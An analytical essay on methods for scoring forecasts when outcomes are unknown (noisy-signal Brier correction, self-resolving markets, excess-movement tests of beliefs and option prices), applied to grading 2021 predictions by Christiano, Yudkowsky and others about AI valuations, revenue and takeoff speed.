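Suppose the signal is wrong 30% of the time when the truth is no (e₀) and 10% of the time when the truth is yes (e₁), and a forecaster gives the event an 80% chance. The ordinary Brier score would be 0.04 if the truth were yes and 0.64 if it were no. The corrected score is −0.06 after a yes signal and 0.94 after a no signal. If the truth is yes, the corrected score averages 0.9 × (−0.06) + 0.1 × 0.94 = 0.04, the same as the ordinary score. If the truth is no, it averages 0.3 × (−0.06) + 0.7 × 0.94 = 0.64, which also matches.

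The correction fails when e₀ and e₁ add up to 1, because the signal then carries no information. When their sum is close to 1, a small mistake in the error rates changes the scores greatly.

Liu and Chen estimate the error rates from forecasters' own reports, which requires many questions and many forecasters. On seven sets of human judgements, their scores ranked people in much the same order as scores against the truth did. *Replication Markets* (2020) reports a similar comparison for predictions about whether works of art would sell above a certain price. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) describes a simpler approach, which applies an ordinary score using an average of everyone's forecasts, adjusted to be more extreme. This approach needs no error rates, but the adjusted average must be unbiased.

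A grader correcting AI valuations this way would have to know how often high prices come before disappointing output. Nobody has a good estimate, because the famous past booms are a biased sample.

### Letting the last forecaster decide

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) comes closest to treating a later price as the truth. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and add their own. After each forecast the market closes with a fixed probability, so nobody knows who will be last. The final forecast is used in place of the outcome to score the earlier ones, and most earlier forecasters are paid the difference between their logarithmic score and the previous forecaster's.

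Suppose the previous forecast was 20%, a new forecaster says 40%, and the final forecast is 50%. The new forecaster earns 0.5 × ln(0.4/0.2) + 0.5 × ln(0.6/0.8), or about 0.20. If the final forecast were 20%, they would lose about 0.09. Someone who copies the previous forecast earns nothing. The last few people receive a flat fee, because a forecaster close to the end could otherwise profit by misleading whoever comes last.

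Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest forecasting is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. The proof assumes that forecasters are rational, start from the same beliefs, and have private information that is independent of one another's once the truth is fixed. Investors in AI companies don't meet the last two conditions. They start with different views, and they watch the same model releases and read the same accounts, so a common misreading could easily survive to the last forecast.

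### Do beliefs and prices move too much?

A later expectation is a good stand-in only if the people who formed it responded sensibly to news. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, found a way to check this without knowing what anyone should have believed. Let π₀ be someone's first probability for an event, π₁ the next, and so on until the answer is known. Applying the decomposition above at each step gives:

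E[(π₁ − π₀)² + (π₂ − π₁)² + …] = π₀(1 − π₀)

If a person updates their beliefs rationally, the average movement of those beliefs equals their uncertainty at the start. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in probability, and uncertainty is the probability that the event happens times the probability that it doesn't. For example, the probability of getting two heads from two coin tosses starts at 25%. If the first toss is tails, it drops to 0%, a movement of 0.0625. If the first toss is heads, it rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, a total movement of 0.3125. The average movement is 0.1875, which equals the starting uncertainty of 0.25 × 0.75.

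People who keep changing their minds without becoming more certain probably give too much weight to the latest news. Total movement can be measured by squaring each change in probability and adding the squares. For someone who starts at 50% and updates correctly, there is less than a 5% chance that this total will exceed 5. Four complete swings from 10% to 90% and back would exceed it.

| Source of the probabilities | Amount of data | Movement compared with what it should be |
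|---|---|---|
| Volunteers forecasting world events, 2011–14 | 3,408 people, 291 events | 20% too much |
| An algorithm forecasting baseball games, 2006–10 | 11,753 games | 7% too little |
| Betfair, a sports betting market | 286,257 events | 5% too much |

The betting market did well, although Augenblick and Rabin first removed very rapid price changes that looked like trading noise. The volunteers did worse, and those who overreacted on one question tended to overreact on others. Someone can fail this test even if they are well calibrated, meaning that events they give a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. For example, a person who remembers only the latest piece of news can be well calibrated but change their mind far too often.

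The test doesn't work on share prices because a probability has to end at 0 or 1, but a company's value has no such limits. Nvidia's value could reasonably swing between $3 trillion and $6 trillion if investors thought the company might end up worth either $20 trillion or almost nothing.

Augenblick and Lazarus (2023), in *A New Test of Excess Movement in Asset Prices*, avoided this problem by using options on the S&P 500 from 1996 to 2018. They calculated, for example, the probability that the index would end about 5% up rather than unchanged, given that it would do one or the other. These probabilities are risk-neutral, so they can move somewhat more than rational beliefs do. Augenblick and Lazarus worked out how much more, depending on how strongly investors dislike risk.

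After a correction for trading noise, the probabilities implied by option prices moved 123% more than the initial uncertainty justified. Only implausibly strong risk aversion could explain that much movement, and in many cases no level of risk aversion could. The excess was almost tenfold in 1996–2000 and absent in 2016–2018, so these results don't show that option prices in 2026 overreacted.

Older tests of this kind, including Shiller's, depend on assumptions about discount rates, as the economist John Cochrane stressed. Augenblick and Lazarus's test depends on them less because it compares options with the same expiry date, which a change in interest rates affects alike. It still assumes that investors' attitudes to nearby outcomes don't change sharply. When they looked for the cause of the excess movement, they found a strong link to measures of overreaction and none to changes in the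 price of risk.

In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) find that people overreact to weak news and underreact to strong news, both in experiments and in betting and financial markets. Most days bring only weak news, so an average price over several months should be a safer stand-in for the outcome than one day's price. Nvidia gained 31% between a Friday and a Monday in November 2026, which would be enough to change many scores.

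### Grading the 2021 predictions about money

The fairest way to grade a prediction is against the thing it was about. Prices can settle predictions about valuations, and the history of prices and profits can settle predictions about investors' foresight, but only output can settle predictions about output.

| Prediction | What can settle it | Grade in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano: huge speculative rises in AI valuations | Prices | Right |
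| Christiano: Nvidia will lag other companies exposed to AI | Relative share prices | Right for a year, very wrong over four |
| Cotra: markets already expect huge further growth in AI | Price history | Right about the direction, but prices were far too low |
| Yudkowsky: investors often react late | Price history | Mostly right about Nvidia |
| Shulman: use of AI chips will grow enormously | Chip sales | Right |
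| Christiano: Codex will earn at most about $320 million a year after five years | Revenue | Almost certainly far too low |
| Christiano: the AI industry can reach a few hundred billion dollars a year fairly smoothly | Revenue | On course |
| Christiano: revenue will probably reach trillions before the end | Revenue | Not yet due |
| Christiano: output will double over four years before it doubles in one | Output | Not yet due |
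| Yudkowsky: growth will stay ordinary until a sudden end | Output | Not yet due |

Christiano's Nvidia bet shows how much a prediction's grade can depend on when it is graded. In the year after he made the bet, Nvidia's shares fell by about 40%, while an index of US-listed chip companies fell by less than 30%. By the time Nvidia's market value passed $5 trillion in October 2025, its shares had risen about tenfold since the bet, and the index had slightly more than doubled.

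The Codex forecast was about one product, while OpenAI and Anthropic were selling about $108 billion a year across all their products by the third quarter of 2026. If only a tenth of that came from coding, coding revenue would still be more than 30 times the figure Christiano gave.

Investors' foresight gets a mixed grade. Nvidia's actual profit in fiscal 2026 was about $120 billion, and two simple alternatives provide baselines for the forecast that its share price implied:

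| Forecast at the start of 2021 | Profit in fiscal 2026 | Squared error in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Profit stays the same | $4.3bn | 11.1 |
| Implied by the share price | $14bn | 4.6 |
| Profit keeps growing as in the previous five years | $31bn | 1.8 |

Investors predicted Nvidia's value much better than someone who expected no change, but worse than someone who extended the trend. That supports Yudkowsky's doubts about investors and Christiano's habit of extrapolating trends, but not Christiano's argument that investors notice profitable opportunities early. However, Nvidia was chosen because it succeeded, and extending the trend would have failed badly for companies whose growth stopped.

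High valuations can count as provisional evidence about output, but they should be discounted because investors can get carried away. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will greatly raise output. They also think valuations like those of 2026 would have had an 80% chance of appearing if it does, and a 50% chance if it doesn't. Seeing the valuations should then raise their estimate from 30% to about 41%. The valuations are evidence that the effect will be large, but not that it will be gradual, since a sudden jump could justify the same prices.

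Yudkowsky's 2021 thresholds for spending on a single AGI project allow a similar calculation. He thought $50 billion would start to be weak evidence for Christiano, and $10 trillion would favour Christiano by a factor of perhaps 20. If the strength of the evidence rises steadily with each tenfold increase in spending between those amounts, the $278 billion that OpenAI expected to use up between 2026 and 2030 would favour Christiano by a factor of about 2.6. That's probably too high, because the company would spend some of the money on serving customers and hasn't spent most of it yet.

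### The best reply from each side

Gradualists can say that they made a risky prediction, that AI revenue, investment and valuations would rise together long before the end, and that all three have done so. When Christiano described a world with trillions of dollars of investment and probably trillions in revenue, Yudkowsky said it sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. Investment is approaching that scale, but revenue isn't.

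Gradualists can also quantify the evidence from revenue. Suppose someone who expects a sudden jump thinks AI revenue beforehand could peak anywhere between $10 million and $10 trillion a year, with each of the six tenfold ranges equally likely. OpenAI and Anthropic alone have already passed four of them. This person saw only about a one-in-three chance that revenue would get this far, while gradualists were nearly certain it would, so the evidence favours gradualists by a factor of about three.

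Discontinuity proponents can answer that nobody on their side made that forecast. A theory about how AI becomes superhuman need not predict how much earlier, weaker systems will earn, just as conservation of energy doesn't predict how fast a radioactive element decays. Yudkowsky had allowed for a hundred-billion-dollar industry in AI companions, and revenue so far doesn't count against someone who always expected at least that much. But this defence gets weaker if revenue reaches trillions, because a theory that fits any amount of revenue can't gain support from low revenue either.

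They can also point out that the scoring favours their opponents until a jump happens. Suppose one forecaster gives a sudden jump a 10% chance each year and another gives it 2%. In every year without a jump, the first falls about 0.085 further behind the second in logarithmic score, which adds up to 0.43 over the five years since 2021. If a jump then happens, the first gains 1.61 on the second, enough to make up for about 19 years without one, though on Yudkowsky's view nobody would be alive to record the score.
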